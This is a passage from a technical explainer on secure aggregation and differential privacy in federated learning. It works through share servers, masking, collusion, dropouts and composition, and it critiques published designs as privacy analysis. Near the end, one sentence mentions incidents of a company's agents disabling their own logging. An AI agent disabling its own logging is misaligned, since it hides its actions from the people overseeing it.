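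Moving to whole numbers doesn't help if the noise is scaled up afterwards. Suppose a company's encoded value is either 17 or 18, and the company draws a whole-number noise value and multiplies it by 4 to reach the right standard deviation. An observer who sees 29 knows the value was 17, because 29 − 17 = 12 is a multiple of 4 and 29 − 18 = 11 is not. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, found this flaw in six published designs in which servers generate the noise jointly. Their attacks on two of these designs, Orchard and DP-BREM⁺, succeeded nearly 100% of the time when the multiplier was 2 or more. Increasing the noise this way makes the flaw worse, because a larger multiplier spreads the possible outputs further apart. Summing over many companies doesn't fix it, because a sum of multiples of 4 is still a multiple of 4. The flaw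 would therefore undermine the sum guarantee as well as the single-update guarantee.

To fix this, the client draws the noise as a whole number on the same grid as the data. A discrete Gaussian gives each integer k a probability proportional to e^(−k²/2s²), where s is the noise level counted in grid steps. With one decimal place, a standard deviation of 2 corresponds to s = 20. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* builds a full protocol around this noise. The client clips its update, then multiplies it by a public random rotation that spreads its length evenly over all coordinates, so that none is large enough to wrap around. It divides by the grid step and rounds at random, so that 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 otherwise, which makes the rounding correct on average. Then it adds discrete Gaussian noise and reduces the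 result modulo p. After the summing, the aggregator decodes the total and reverses the rotation.

In this order, rounding comes before the noise, so it affects privacy. Rounding can make an update longer, and the noise has to cover the longer update. Under the paper's formula, with a million parameters and C = 1, a grid step of 0.01 raises the length the noise must cover from 1 to about 5.1. A step of 0.001 raises it only to about 1.12 but takes about three more bits per number. With 16 bits per value and noise sized for the sum, the protocol was nearly as accurate as having a trusted aggregator add the noise.

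The sum of several discrete Gaussians is not exactly a discrete Gaussian, which could complicate the guarantee for the sum, but the same paper bounds the difference. For 100 companies with s = 20, the bound is far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

*Are We There Yet?* also found that the time discrete samplers take depends on the size of the noise they draw, including in a library from Google. Someone who can time a company's computer could therefore learn something about the noise and subtract it. Companies can avoid this by drawing the noise well in advance and sending their shares at a fixed time.

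The share servers could instead generate the noise jointly, so that no one knows it and no company can subtract its own noise from the sum. This used to be impractical because the older method took Fu and Wang about 61 seconds to produce a single Gaussian value between two servers over a wide-area network. Their own sampler is 190 to 1,317 times as fast, but a million-parameter model needs a million values in every round. A company can generate noise locally in a fraction of a second, and that noise protects it even if all the servers collude.

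### When a share server fails

With additive sharing, one lost server stops the round, and Wei and colleagues leave the handling of failures to future work.

Threshold sharing lets a round finish when a server is offline, but it also lets an attacker recover the secret by breaking into fewer servers. Suppose each of three servers is offline in 1% of rounds, independently of the others. Additive sharing needs all three, so about 3% of rounds fail. If any two are enough, only about 0.03% fail. Now suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into each server, again independently. With additive sharing, the attacker has to break into all three, and the chance of that is one in a million. With a threshold of two, the chance is about 0.03%, or 300 times as high.

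This calculation assumes that servers are compromised independently, which makes both designs look safer than they may be. Three servers at the same cloud provider, or running the same software, can be compromised together. *Federated learning with differential privacy and an untrusted aggregator* (Liu, 2023) makes a related objection to any design that splits the aggregator into, say, three servers in separate organisations, because users must still trust that an attacker can't compromise two of them. The objection is fair, and additive sharing only partly answers it, by raising the number of servers an attacker must compromise from two to three.

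A federation of companies can probably tolerate the failures, because it has few servers, professionals run them, and the companies can repeat a failed round. When they repeat one, they should send the same noisy updates again. If they drew fresh noise, anyone who obtained both versions would learn more about the gradient.

Phones, however, often drop out. In *DisAgg*, a randomly chosen committee of clients acts as the share servers. Its threshold sharing lets the round finish even when some of them drop out. *DisAgg* also packs many values into each share. *DMM*, by Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou, gives the general rule for packing. If k values go into one set of shares and any t_c shares must reveal nothing, then recovering the values takes t_c + k shares. So packing saves communication but leaves less room for dropouts.

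### One list of clients

Client failures are more dangerous because they can expose the clients that stay. Suppose Company C's message reaches Servers 1 and 2 but not Server 3. Server 3's total is then 74 instead of 79, and the aggregator decodes 41 instead of 46. That result looks plausible, but with a large p the error would usually be far larger, because the missing share is a random number.

To avoid this, all servers have to leave Company C out. Their totals become 67, 17 and 74, which add up to 57 modulo 101, the sum of 17 and 40. Now suppose that C's message to Server 3 was only late, and that the servers, trying to be helpful, also send totals that include C. The aggregator has two sums, 46 and 57, and subtracts:

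46 − 57 = −11

This is Company C's noisy value. The secret sharing has not protected C, even though every server followed its instructions and nobody disclosed a secret. C's only remaining protection is the noise it added itself, which gives μ = 1 at a standard deviation of 2 and μ = 10 at 0.2.

So the servers must agree on one list of clients before any of them releases a total, and each must release only one total per round. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) uses several aggregators, and its protocol has a server send each of them the list of participants. But if the aggregator distributes the list, it could send different lists to different servers, so the servers have to compare lists or the companies have to sign them. DDP-SA's published algorithm assumes that every client's shares arrive and has no step for agreeing on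 a list, which is the first thing to add for any real federation.

### Using a single server

A federation that can't find several independent operators can do without share servers. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) had each pair of clients agree on a random mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Take the same three values, 17, 40 and −11, and suppose the masks are 25 for A and B, 60 for A and C, and 33 for B and C:

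- A sends 17 + 25 + 60 = 102, which is 1 modulo 101.
- B sends 40 − 25 + 33 = 48.
- C sends −11 − 60 − 33 = −104, which is 98 modulo 101.

The aggregator adds 1, 48 and 98 and gets 147, or 46 modulo 101, because every mask cancels.

If the masks are truly random, the three messages reveal nothing except their sum, no matter how much computing power the aggregator has. However, each pair must exchange a mask as long as the update. With a million parameters of four bytes each, a company in a federation of 100 would handle 99 masks of 4 MB, or about 400 MB, every round. Bonawitz and colleagues instead have each pair agree on a short secret seed using Diffie–Hellman key agreement, then stretch it into a long mask with a pseudorandom generator. Secrecy then depends on the assumption that no feasible computation can recover the seed from the public messages or distinguish the stretched mask from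 a random one. An aggregator that stored the masked updates could remove the masks years later if someone broke Diffie–Hellman, for example with a large enough quantum computer.

Additive sharing avoids this weakness only in part. The share servers never hold enough information to recover an update, however much computing power they gain. But the shares travel over the internet, and Wei and colleagues assume that an eavesdropper can't watch all the links at once, without relying on encryption. Companies would be wise to encrypt the links anyway, but an eavesdropper who recorded every link and later broke the encryption could still add the shares together to recover the update.

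Dropouts are harder to handle with masks. Suppose C goes offline before sending its message. The messages from A and B add up to 49, which still includes the masks 60 and 33 that they share with C. A and B have to reveal those masks so that the aggregator can subtract them and get 57. If C's message then arrives late, the aggregator can add the same masks to it and recover C's value, since 98 + 60 + 33 = 191, which is 90 modulo 101, or −11. An aggregator could also cause this deliberately by falsely reporting that C has dropped out.

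Bonawitz and colleagues close this gap with a second mask that each client draws for itself. The clients use threshold sharing to split the secrets behind both kinds of mask among themselves. The remaining clients then help reconstruct the pairwise masks of clients that dropped out and the private masks of clients that stayed. An honest client never reveals both kinds of share for the same client. Because a dishonest aggregator could send different clients different lists of survivors, the protocol adds a round in which the clients sign the list and check one another's signatures. Share servers also need to agree on one client list, but here the clients reach that agreement themselves. A registry of identities also keeps the aggregator from inventing clients.

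Later designs mostly try to reduce the overhead of masking. *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* bases the mask on learning with errors, a mathematical problem in which small random errors make a set of equations hard to solve. The noise that clients add for privacy also serves as these errors. For 500 clients with 20,000 values each, this design cut the server's computing time from several minutes to a few seconds.

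Either approach is workable for 100 named companies that are always online. Masking needs no outside operators, but it needs enough honest companies, and its protocol has more steps where an implementer can make a mistake. Additive sharing is simpler, but its secrecy depends on at least one operator not colluding.

### What the DDP-SA experiment found

Wei and colleagues tested their design on a very small problem. They drew 10,000 pairs of random numbers x₁ and x₂ and computed y = x₁ + x₂ + 1 for each. The model had to learn this formula, so it had three parameters (two weights and a constant). Two to six clients divided the 6,000 training examples among themselves and split each value among three share servers. The results below are for ε = 0.1.

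They compared four methods and measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in y that the model explains on test data:

| Method | Test R² | Rounds to converge | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.9999 | 1,041 | 6.5 |
| Secret sharing alone | 0.9999 | 1,035 | 8 |
| Noise alone | 0.9357 | 1,222 | 8.4 |
| Noise and secret sharing (DDP-SA) | 0.9666 | 1,218 | 10 |

The first two rows show that the encoding works, since splitting and rounding to ten decimals did not measurably reduce accuracy. The last two rows are the basis for the claim that DDP-SA is substantially more accurate than local noise alone and can therefore reach a given accuracy with a smaller privacy budget.

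Secret sharing can't explain that difference. According to the paper, both methods use the same clipping threshold, Laplace noise scale, optimiser and optimiser settings. With noise alone, the aggregator receives each noisy update and averages them, while with sharing it receives only their sum and divides by the number of clients. For the same updates, the two averages differ only by rounding in the tenth decimal place, so running both methods with the same random draws should produce almost identical models.

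Something else must have produced the gap. It could be chance, since the researchers average over "multiple runs" without saying how many. But they report that DDP-SA beat noise alone at every value of ε from 0.1 to 0.6 and for every number of clients, and if the gap were due to chance, noise alone would probably have won sometimes. An unnoticed difference between the two programs seems more likely. Either way, a designer shouldn't count on adding secret sharing to local noise to improve accuracy. Secret sharing improves accuracy only when it allows the clients to add less noise, as in the designs that size the noise for the sum, and DDP-SA leaves the noise unchanged.

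### What a round costs

In DDP-SA, clipping took 548 of the roughly 595 milliseconds that each client spent on protection in a round, because the client has to compute and clip a separate gradient for every record. Splitting the values into shares took half a millisecond, and sending them took 46. The client was sending only nine numbers, so the sending time was mostly network delay and is a poor guide to how long sending would take for a large model.

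Communication is easier to extrapolate. With three share servers, a company sends three numbers for every parameter instead of one. For a million parameters of four bytes each, that is 12 MB per round instead of 4 MB. Each share server receives 400 MB from the 100 companies. The aggregator receives three totals, or 12 MB, instead of 400 MB. An ordinary business connection would easily handle a company's traffic.

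Masks need even less traffic. For 1,024 clients with about a million 16-bit values each, Bonawitz and colleagues measured 1.73 times the traffic of sending the values unprotected. Much of that increase is unavoidable, since the sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers needs 26 bits. *SecFD-FL* (2026), a system for forecasting demand at electric vehicle charging stations, used masks with five clients and a model of 46,860 parameters. Each client uploaded 183 KB per round, the same as without masks. The clients exchanged keys once, which took 640 bytes in total, or 64 bytes per pair of clients. Generating the masks took about 10 milliseconds per round, less than 0.1% of the training time. At 64 bytes per pair, 100 companies would exchange about 317 KB of keys.

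Protocols that need only one message per client use more bandwidth. In *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025), a client uploads about 6.3 MB to send 65,536 values, 12 times their unencrypted size, regardless of the number of clients. *DisAgg* keeps the uploads smaller and moves much of the work to its committee. In a simulated round with 100,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, it took 65 seconds, compared with 298 for OPA, the fastest earlier protocol of this type. With a million clients and a million parameters, however, each committee member would have to download over 12 GB per round in the fastest configuration. A larger committee would reduce this to about 269 MB, and the protocol would still be three times as fast as OPA.

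The table compares upload sizes when one client sends a million values. The figures in the last two rows are extrapolated from the settings used in the papers.

| Design | Upload per client and round |
|---|---|
| No protection | 4 MB |
| Pairwise masks, as in Bonawitz and colleagues | 4 MB, plus keys and shares of secrets |
| Additive sharing with three servers | 12 MB |
| *DisAgg*, fastest configuration for a million clients | about 19 MB |
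| *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* | about 96 MB |

Sending only part of the update can reduce a client's upload more than any choice of protocol. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), each client sends only k entries of its gradient, and the upload is roughly 8 × k numbers plus a few short seeds. For 10,000 entries out of a million, with 32-bit numbers, that is about 0.3 MB. But to hide which entries each client chose, the servers shuffle a full-length vector for every client, so the traffic between them still grows with the size of the whole model times the number of clients.

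All these figures rise when the protocol must also withstand parties that cheat. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) compared several variants with 10 to 70 simulated clients. The secure variant with the least overhead assumed semi-honest parties, and the one built for malicious parties had more overhead because it added commitments, signatures, acknowledgements and consistency checks. Competing companies would probably want at least the check on the client list, even if they trust one another with the rest.

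## What one round guarantees against each observer

At the end of a round, the aggregator has the noisy sum and a separate total from each share server. A server's operator might also secretly give it the individual shares. As long as at least one share server keeps its individual shares private, the aggregator learns nothing about a company beyond what the noisy sum reveals. A short proof follows.

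### Faking the evidence from the total alone

In the example of three companies with encoded values 17, 40 and −11, suppose that Servers 1 and 2 pool everything they have with the aggregator. The coalition then holds two of the three shares from each company and the server totals 37, 31 and 79, which add up to 46 modulo 101. These numbers would be the same if Company A's value were 50 instead of 17 and Company C's were −44 instead of −11. A's third share would then be 59 instead of 26, and C's would be 73 instead of 5. Server 3 would add 59, 48 and 73 modulo 101 and still get 79. The companies would also have drawn the shares the coalition holds with the same probability. From the shares and totals, the coalition learns only that the three values add up to 46 modulo 101.

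Cryptographers generalise this with a simulator, a procedure that receives only the noisy total and generates a fake version of everything the coalition would have seen. If the fake version has the same probability distribution as the real one, the coalition could have simulated what it saw from the total alone, so it learns nothing beyond the total.

Suppose there are n companies with encoded noisy values y₁, …, yₙ, which add up to Y modulo p. There are m share servers, and all of them except Server m collude with the aggregator. The simulator works like this:

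1. For each company, draw m − 1 random numbers between 0 and p − 1. These play the shares that the colluding servers hold.
2. Add up each colluding server's shares to get its total, T₁ to Tₘ₋₁.
3. Set Server m's total to Tₘ = Y − (T₁ + … + Tₘ₋₁) modulo p.

In a real round, any m − 1 of a company's shares are independent and uniformly random, whatever its value is, so the numbers from step 1 have the same distribution as the real ones. The real totals must add up to Y, so Tₘ has only one possible value given the others, and step 3 computes it. The fake and the real evidence therefore have the same distribution for every possible set of company values.

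It doesn't matter which server stays honest. A company computes one of its shares by subtraction, but that share also looks random to any coalition missing at least one of the random shares, because the missing share shifts it by an unknown random amount.

The earlier proof of post-processing covered only fixed computations, but the simulator uses its own random numbers as well as Y. For each possible outcome of the random draws, the simulator is a fixed computation, so the privacy inequality holds, and it still holds after averaging over the draws. Any limit on what the noisy total reveals therefore also limits what the whole coalition learns.

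*The communication cost of security and privacy in federated frequency estimation* (Chen, Özgür and colleagues, 2022) states the same requirement in information-theoretic terms. Once the server knows the sum, the clients' messages must carry no further information about their data, however the data are distributed. *Distributed HDMM* (Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues, 2025) gives a simulation proof for a protocol that answers many counting questions about data spread over thousands of clients. It treats secure aggregation as a black box that outputs a sum. For additive sharing, that box contains the three steps above.

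### What the total reveals

The 100 companies' independent noise has a combined standard deviation of 20 in each coordinate of the total, and replacing one company's update still changes the total by at most 2. So μ = 2/20 = 0.1 for someone who sees only the total, compared with μ = 1 for someone who obtains the company's own noisy update.

At δ = 0.00001, this cuts ε from about 4.4 to about 0.34. Outside rare exceptions, the evidence can shift the odds by a factor of at most 1.4, down from 80. An observer choosing between two equally likely updates is right 52% of the time instead of 69%. An observer who accepts a 5% false alarm rate catches the true case 6% of the time, compared with 5% for raising the alarm at random.

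*The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* gives the corresponding formula for noise drawn as whole numbers. Its privacy parameter is roughly C/(√n·σ), where n counts only the trustworthy clients. In the worked example this is 0.05, and doubling it to cover replacement gives 0.1 again. If the companies round their updates to a grid with steps of 0.001 before adding noise, the rounding lengthens the updates and raises the 0.1 to about 0.11 for a model with a million parameters.

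An assessor may see a larger ε for the same design and the same noise. For μ = 0.1, the exact conversion gives ε = 0.34, while the quick formula in both this paper and *Distributed HDMM* gives ε ≈ 0.48. The quick formula is more convenient but less precise.

These figures cover a single round, and the privacy loss grows with each additional round. They also limit only what a company's own update reveals about it, not what the other 99 updates reveal.

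### The gain is √n

The improvement from 1 to 0.1 is a factor of √100. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) seems to get this factor wrong. It describes a protocol with which institutions such as hospitals jointly check whether a shared model treats demographic groups alike. Each participant adds Laplace noise of scale σ to a few counts and encrypts them, and the participants decrypt only the sum. The leading term in the paper's formula for ε is proportional to 1/(σn).

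Independent noise can't deliver that. In their proof about accuracy, Ali and colleagues correctly give the variance of the summed noise as 2nσ², so its standard deviation grows with √n. One record moves the sum by the same amount however many institutions take part, so ε should shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Going from 100 to 400 participants should therefore halve ε, but their formula cuts it to a quarter. They appear to have accounted for averaging shrinking one record's influence by a factor of n, but not for it also shrinking the noise by a factor of √n. The formula's constants are generous, so the stated ε may not be too low in a small federation, but the error grows with the number of participants.

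A gain of n is possible if all the companies add the same noise. The 100 identical draws would add up to noise with a standard deviation of 200, and μ would fall to 0.01. Some earlier designs had clients draw their noise from a shared secret seed. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism* rejects this approach because a single curious client knows all the noise and can subtract it. Independent noise protects less well against an aggregator acting alone, but each colluder can remove only its own small part.

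### When companies and servers collude

Suppose that c companies join the coalition. They can tell the aggregator their updates, their noise and all their shares. The simulation still works if the simulator receives these too, and the coalition can subtract the colluders' values from the total. What remains is the noisy sum of the honest companies, with noise of standard deviation 2√(100 − c), so

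μ = 1/√(100 − c)

If all m share servers collude, secret sharing gives no protection, because they can add up each company's shares and recover its noisy update. Only the company knows the noise, so the servers cannot remove it, and the single-update guarantee of μ = 1 still holds.

The table shows what each coalition learns about one honest company. The last column is for companies that add noise of standard deviation 0.2, which is only enough to protect the sum.

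| Who pools their information | What they obtain | μ, noise 2 | ε at δ = 0.00001, noise 2 | μ, noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to m − 1 share servers, without the total | Random numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The aggregator and up to m − 1 share servers | Noisy sum of 100 updates | 0.1 | 0.34 | 1 |
| The same, plus 50 companies | Noisy sum of 50 updates | 0.14 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| The same, plus 90 companies | Noisy sum of 10 updates | 0.32 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
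| The same, plus all 99 other companies | The company's noisy update | 1 | 4.4 | 10 |
| All m share servers, with or without anyone else | The company's noisy update | 1 | 4.4 | 10 |

An ordinary participant that works out the total from successive versions of the model can learn nearly as much as the aggregator. Once it subtracts its own contribution, its μ is 1/√99, or 0.1005.

Collusion among companies raises μ slowly at first. It takes 75 colluders to double μ from 0.1 to 0.2, but only 14 more to push it past 0.3. Collusion among servers has no effect until the last server joins, and then μ jumps from 0.1 to 1, or from 1 to 10 with the smaller noise. So for a federation that uses noise of 0.2, who runs the share servers matters far more than whether a few members collude, and more than any further tuning of the noise.

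Companies that set their noise level for the sum can allow for colluders in advance. Sedimo and colleagues assume that at most a fraction θ of the clients collude, and they divide the noise variance each client would otherwise add by 1 − θ. (In one passage they multiply by θ instead, which would mean no noise in a fully honest federation, but their algorithm and proof use the correct formula.) In the worked example, to keep μ at 1 against 50 colluders, each company needs to add noise with standard deviation 0.28 instead of 0.2. The standard deviation rises to 0.63 against 90 colluders and 2 against 99.

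That last figure is local noise. Planning for everyone else to collude leads to local differential privacy, but most federations could use an intermediate level of noise. Planning for 90 colluders out of 100 is already very cautious, and it cuts the noise on the sum from 20 to 6.3. But if every share server colludes, μ for a single update is 3.2, whereas full local noise would keep it at 1.

### When companies drop out

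A company that drops out weakens the guarantee as much as one that colludes, because its noise is missing from the total, while the coalition can subtract a colluding company's noise. If 30 of the 100 companies go offline before sending their shares, the noise in the total has standard deviation 2√70 ≈ 16.7, and μ rises from 0.1 to 0.12. With d companies missing and c colluding, μ = 1/√(100 − c − d). The experiments in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism* also show that privacy weakens gradually as clients drop out.

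According to the paper, the aggregator can also add the missing noise itself. With 30 companies gone, it would add fresh noise of standard deviation 11 to the total before updating the model, which brings the total noise back to 20. The added noise protects the companies against each other and against whoever later uses the model, but not against the aggregator, which knows what it added.

With local noise, a company can mostly ignore dropouts, since its μ can't exceed 1 even if it is the only one left. When noise is sized for the sum, dropouts weaken the guarantee, so the federation needs a minimum number of participants, below which the share servers refuse to release their totals. Chen and colleagues include such a minimum in their definition of security, which requires that the server learn nothing about anyone's data if too many users drop out. The noise calculation has to allow for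 both dropouts and colluders. To keep μ from exceeding 1 with up to 20 of the 100 companies missing and up to 20 others colluding, each company needs noise of 2/√60, or about 0.26. If all 100 take part and none collude, the sum carries 29% more noise than it needed.

The share servers have to enforce the minimum number of companies themselves, because that minimum is meant to protect against the aggregator. They also have to count only real companies, since an aggregator that can enrol fake ones can reach any minimum.

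### What Wei and colleagues prove

Wei and colleagues use post-processing to prove that DDP-SA has the same ε and δ as local noise alone. The result is correct and holds in every row of the table.

In a corollary, they argue that secret sharing causes no extra privacy loss because an adversary who sees only some of the shares sees random numbers. The conclusion holds even for an adversary who has every share, by post-processing, so a client keeps its local guarantee even if the secret sharing fails. The argument about shares doesn't by itself cover the aggregator, which also sees the servers' totals. Covering the aggregator requires the simulation.

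The corollary also states that the combination's privacy budget is "equal" to that of local noise, which is misleading for an observer of the sum. In the worked example, the bound for the aggregator is μ = 1, but the true value is 0.1. Wei and colleagues say that DDP-SA protects clients better in practice than local noise alone, since the server sees only aggregates, but they don't quantify the difference. A company that relied on the theorem alone would conclude that the share servers added no measurable privacy, and might reasonably decide not to pay for them.

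Part of the difficulty is that DDP-SA uses Laplace noise. It reports guarantees with δ = 0, and for a sum of Laplace noises such a guarantee doesn't improve as the number of clients grows. If each client adds Laplace noise of scale b, the density of one client's noise falls by a factor of e for every further distance b from zero. Far from zero, the density of the summed noise falls at almost the same rate, however many clients there are. A very extreme total therefore gives an observer as much evidence as an extreme value from a single client would. With δ = 0 the guarantee has to cover extreme totals, however rare they are, so "equal" is right by this measure.

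Those totals almost never occur, though, and the sum typically protects the client better than its noise alone. Take DDP-SA's setting of ε = 0.1 per record, with six clients, and suppose that swapping one dataset for its neighbour changes a single coordinate of the gradient by the full threshold. An observer who has the client's own noisy gradient guesses the right dataset 52.4% of the time, while an observer who has only the sum of all six guesses right 50.6% of the time. The sum reduces the observer's advantage over random guessing by about three quarters, even though ε is still 0.1.

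A guarantee with δ = 0 can improve with the number of clients if they draw a different kind of noise. Chowdhury and Zhou (2022), in *Distributed Differential Privacy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, study systems that learn from users' ratings which of several options works best. Each user adds noise based on the Pólya distribution, and the users' noises sum to exactly the discrete Laplace noise that a trusted server would have added. This protects the sum very well but barely protects individual reports. For a count that one user can change by at most 1, with 100 users and ε = 0.34 for the total, each user's noise is exactly zero more than 97% of the time, so anyone who obtained a single noisy report would usually see the true value.

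A company assessing a design should ask for both the privacy loss from its own noisy update and the loss from the sum, because neither determines the other. Both figures should use the same convention for neighbouring inputs and the same δ.

### Secrecy that rests on a hard problem

The simulation proof holds against an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could remove the pairwise masks that Bonawitz and colleagues use, so with masks, the only limit on the probability ratio that holds against every observer is the one from each company's own noise.

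Mironov, Pandey and colleagues (2009), in *Computational differential privacy*, dealt with this by requiring the guarantee to hold only against efficient observers. In the version that *Towards Separating Computational and Statistical Differential Privacy* (2023) sets out, the observer is any program A with realistic running time, which looks at the evidence and outputs 0 or 1. For neighbouring inputs x and x′, the requirement is

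Pr[A(evidence from x) = 1] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(evidence from x′) = 1] + a negligible term

As the key gets longer, the negligible term shrinks faster than one over any power of the key length. A stricter version of the definition requires a simulator, which is a second mechanism that is differentially private in the ordinary sense and whose output no efficient program can tell apart from the real evidence.

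Pairwise masks meet the stricter version by the same argument as additive sharing, with one extra step that replaces the stretched masks with truly random ones, one pair of companies at a time. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 companies. If no feasible program can tell one stretched mask from a random one with an advantage above, say, 10⁻²⁰, then none can tell the original protocol from the version whose masks are all random with an advantage above about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. When all the masks are random, the messages reveal only the noisy total, for which μ = 0.1. The replacement adds around 10⁻¹⁶ to δ, which is negligible compared with 0.00001.

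*Selective MPC* (2021), a protocol for computing private statistics across several servers, also combines differential privacy of the result with secrecy of the computation. It achieves computational differential privacy against a semi-honest adversary that controls a limited number of servers and clients. But *SoK* (Meisingseth and Rechberger, 2025) reviews fifteen years of work and finds many versions of differential privacy adapted to particular protocols. A claim of computational differential privacy therefore needs to specify which parties the adversary controls and whether it follows the protocol.

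A single trusted party usually has little reason to accept a computational privacy guarantee instead of a stronger, unconditional one. According to *On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (2021), Groce, Katz and Yerukhimovich showed that a wide range of computationally private mechanisms run by one party can be turned into ordinary differentially private ones. The weaker guarantee is useful when every party holds its own data and trusts nobody, because cryptography then lets the parties jointly imitate any efficient mechanism that a trusted party could have run. In the worked example, the trusted party would add noise of 2 to the sum, while local noise adds 20.

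That gain requires an extra assumption. The same paper describes a result by Goyal, Mironov, Pandey and Sahai for two parties who compute a yes-or-no function of their data. Without cryptography, their accuracy falls short of a trusted party's by a constant amount, and any computationally private protocol that closes the gap implies the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The companies can get accuracy close to a trusted aggregator's by assuming either that some problem is hard or that at least one share server is honest. If they assume neither, they have to add local noise.

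An honest share server that deletes its shares after the round protects that round permanently, at least if nobody recorded the traffic on the links. Masking based on Diffie–Hellman protects the round only while that problem stays hard, so it has to stay hard for as long as the information matters. If an aggregator stored the masked updates and Diffie–Hellman were broken ten years later, the aggregator could learn as much as a full coalition of share servers, with μ = 1 for each company's update if the companies used noise of 2, and μ = 10 if they used 0.2. By then, a list of incidents in which a company's agents disabled their own logging might be harmless, or it might be evidence in a lawsuit.

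In practice, additive sharing also usually loses its unconditional guarantee, because computers rarely draw millions of truly random numbers and instead expand a seed, as the masks do. With a cryptographic generator, this brings back the negligible term and little else. The loss can be much worse with the ordinary generators that numerical software often uses by default, because an observer who sees enough output from some of these generators can reconstruct the rest. Suppose a company draws the shares for Servers 1 and 2 from such a generator and computes Server 3's share by subtraction. Server 1 could work out Server 2's shares from its own, and Servers 1 and 3 could then recover the company's noisy update together, although the design was supposed to require all three servers.

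## Adding up the loss over many rounds

An observer who keeps the outputs of every round can combine them, so the privacy loss from one round understates what a training run reveals. In the worked example, one round has μ = 0.1 for someone who sees the noisy sum and μ = 1 for someone who obtains a company's own noisy update. Composition theorems convert these per-round values into a total for all 100 rounds.

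### Three rules for the total

Suppose an interviewer asks one of Warner's respondents the same question twice, and the respondent spins again each time. Two yeses are 3 × 3 = 9 times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, proves the general rule in the same way. If the noise in each round is independent, the probabilities multiply, so the values of ε add up. The values of δ add up too. Under this rule, called basic composition, 100 rounds at ε = 0.34 give a total of ε = 34.

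Basic composition assumes that the observer gets the strongest possible evidence in every round, which almost never happens. With Laplace noise, as Steinke shows, it requires every draw to fall on the same side of zero. Over 100 rounds the chance of that is about one in 10³⁰. Advanced composition ignores such cases, at the price of a small extra failure probability δ′. For T rounds that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private,

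ε_total = ε√(2T ln(1/δ′)) + Tε(e^ε − 1), δ_total = Tδ + δ′

The square-root term accounts for chance variation in the evidence, which is limited because evidence for and against the true input partly cancels. The other term accounts for the evidence's slow drift towards the true input.

Gaussian noise allows an exact rule. The evidence from one round is the logarithm of the probability ratio between two candidate inputs, and Steinke shows that it follows a normal distribution with mean μ²/2 and variance μ². Independent normal variables add up to another normal variable, so after T rounds the mean is Tμ²/2 and the variance is Tμ². A single round with a loss of μ√T would produce exactly the same distribution. When the rounds differ, *Identification, Amplification and Measurement* (2022) gives the rule as

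μ_total = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_T²)

The table shows the total ε for the worked example under each rule.

| Rule | δ for the whole run | ε, noisy sums | ε, one company's noisy updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.001 | 34 | 440 |
| Advanced | 0.001 | 30 | about 35,000 |
| Gaussian | 0.00001 | 4.4 | 92 |

Advanced composition is hardly better than basic composition for the sums and far worse for the single updates, because e^ε − 1 is about 79 when ε is 4.4. It helps only when each round's ε is small. The Gaussian rule gives a much lower ε, even with a δ 100 times smaller. Basic and advanced composition both start from a single pair (ε, δ) per round, and *Gaussian Differential Privacy* argues that no such pair can describe a composed guarantee exactly. An assessor should therefore combine the values of μ across rounds and convert to ε once, at the end.

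All three rules require fresh noise in every round. If a company drew its noise once and reused it, an observer could subtract one noisy update from the next and see exactly how the company's update had changed. The updates don't need to be independent. A company's update in round 2 depends on the model, which depends on the output of round 1, but the limit for round 2 holds whatever round 1 produced.

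### The example after 100 rounds

Over 100 rounds, the sum guarantee weakens from μ = 0.1 to μ = 1, so all 100 sums together can reveal as much about a company as one of its own noisy updates. The single-update guarantee weakens from μ = 1 to μ = 10. If every share server colludes, the noise gives a company reasonable protection for one round but almost none over all 100, so its privacy over the full run depends on at least one server not colluding.

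Less privacy is lost if the servers collude in only some rounds. If all of them pool their shares in a single round, the total is √(99 × 0.1² + 1²), or μ ≈ 1.4. If they do it in ten rounds, μ is about 3.3. Share servers should therefore delete each round's shares as soon as they have released their totals, so that someone who breaks into all of them in round 90 can't recover the shares from the first 89 rounds.

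For n companies, T rounds and noise of standard deviation σ per company, the sum guarantee is

μ = (2C/σ) · √(T/n)

With 100 companies and 100 rounds, the square root is 1, so the whole run has μ = 2/σ. A noise of 2, the amount that hides one company's update in one round, therefore gives μ = 1 for the sums over the whole run. The smaller noise of 0.2 gave μ = 1 for one sum but gives μ = 10 over 100 rounds, so the companies can't use it for a run this long and lose the accuracy it seemed to offer.

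If the companies fix the total μ in advance, quadrupling the number of rounds requires doubling the noise in each, which cancels the benefit of averaging over more rounds. Extra rounds help only because the model changes between rounds, so the companies compute later updates at a better point.

Using fewer companies per round doesn't reduce the loss from the sums either. Suppose ten of the 100 companies take part in each round, so that each company takes part in about ten rounds. The noise on each sum is then 6.3, which gives μ = 0.32 per round and μ = 1 again over ten rounds. The loss from a company's own noisy updates falls from μ = 10 to μ = 3.2, but the noise on each round's average triples.

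Random selection improves the guarantee against an observer who doesn't know who took part. If an (ε, δ)-private procedure runs on a random n out of N inputs, *On Differentially Private Sampling from Gaussian and Product Distributions* (2023) gives the new ε as ln(1 + (n/N)(e^ε − 1)), which would cut ε from 1.2 to about 0.21 per round here. But the share servers must agree on a list of participants, so the aggregator can probably find out who took part.

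### DDP-SA's total

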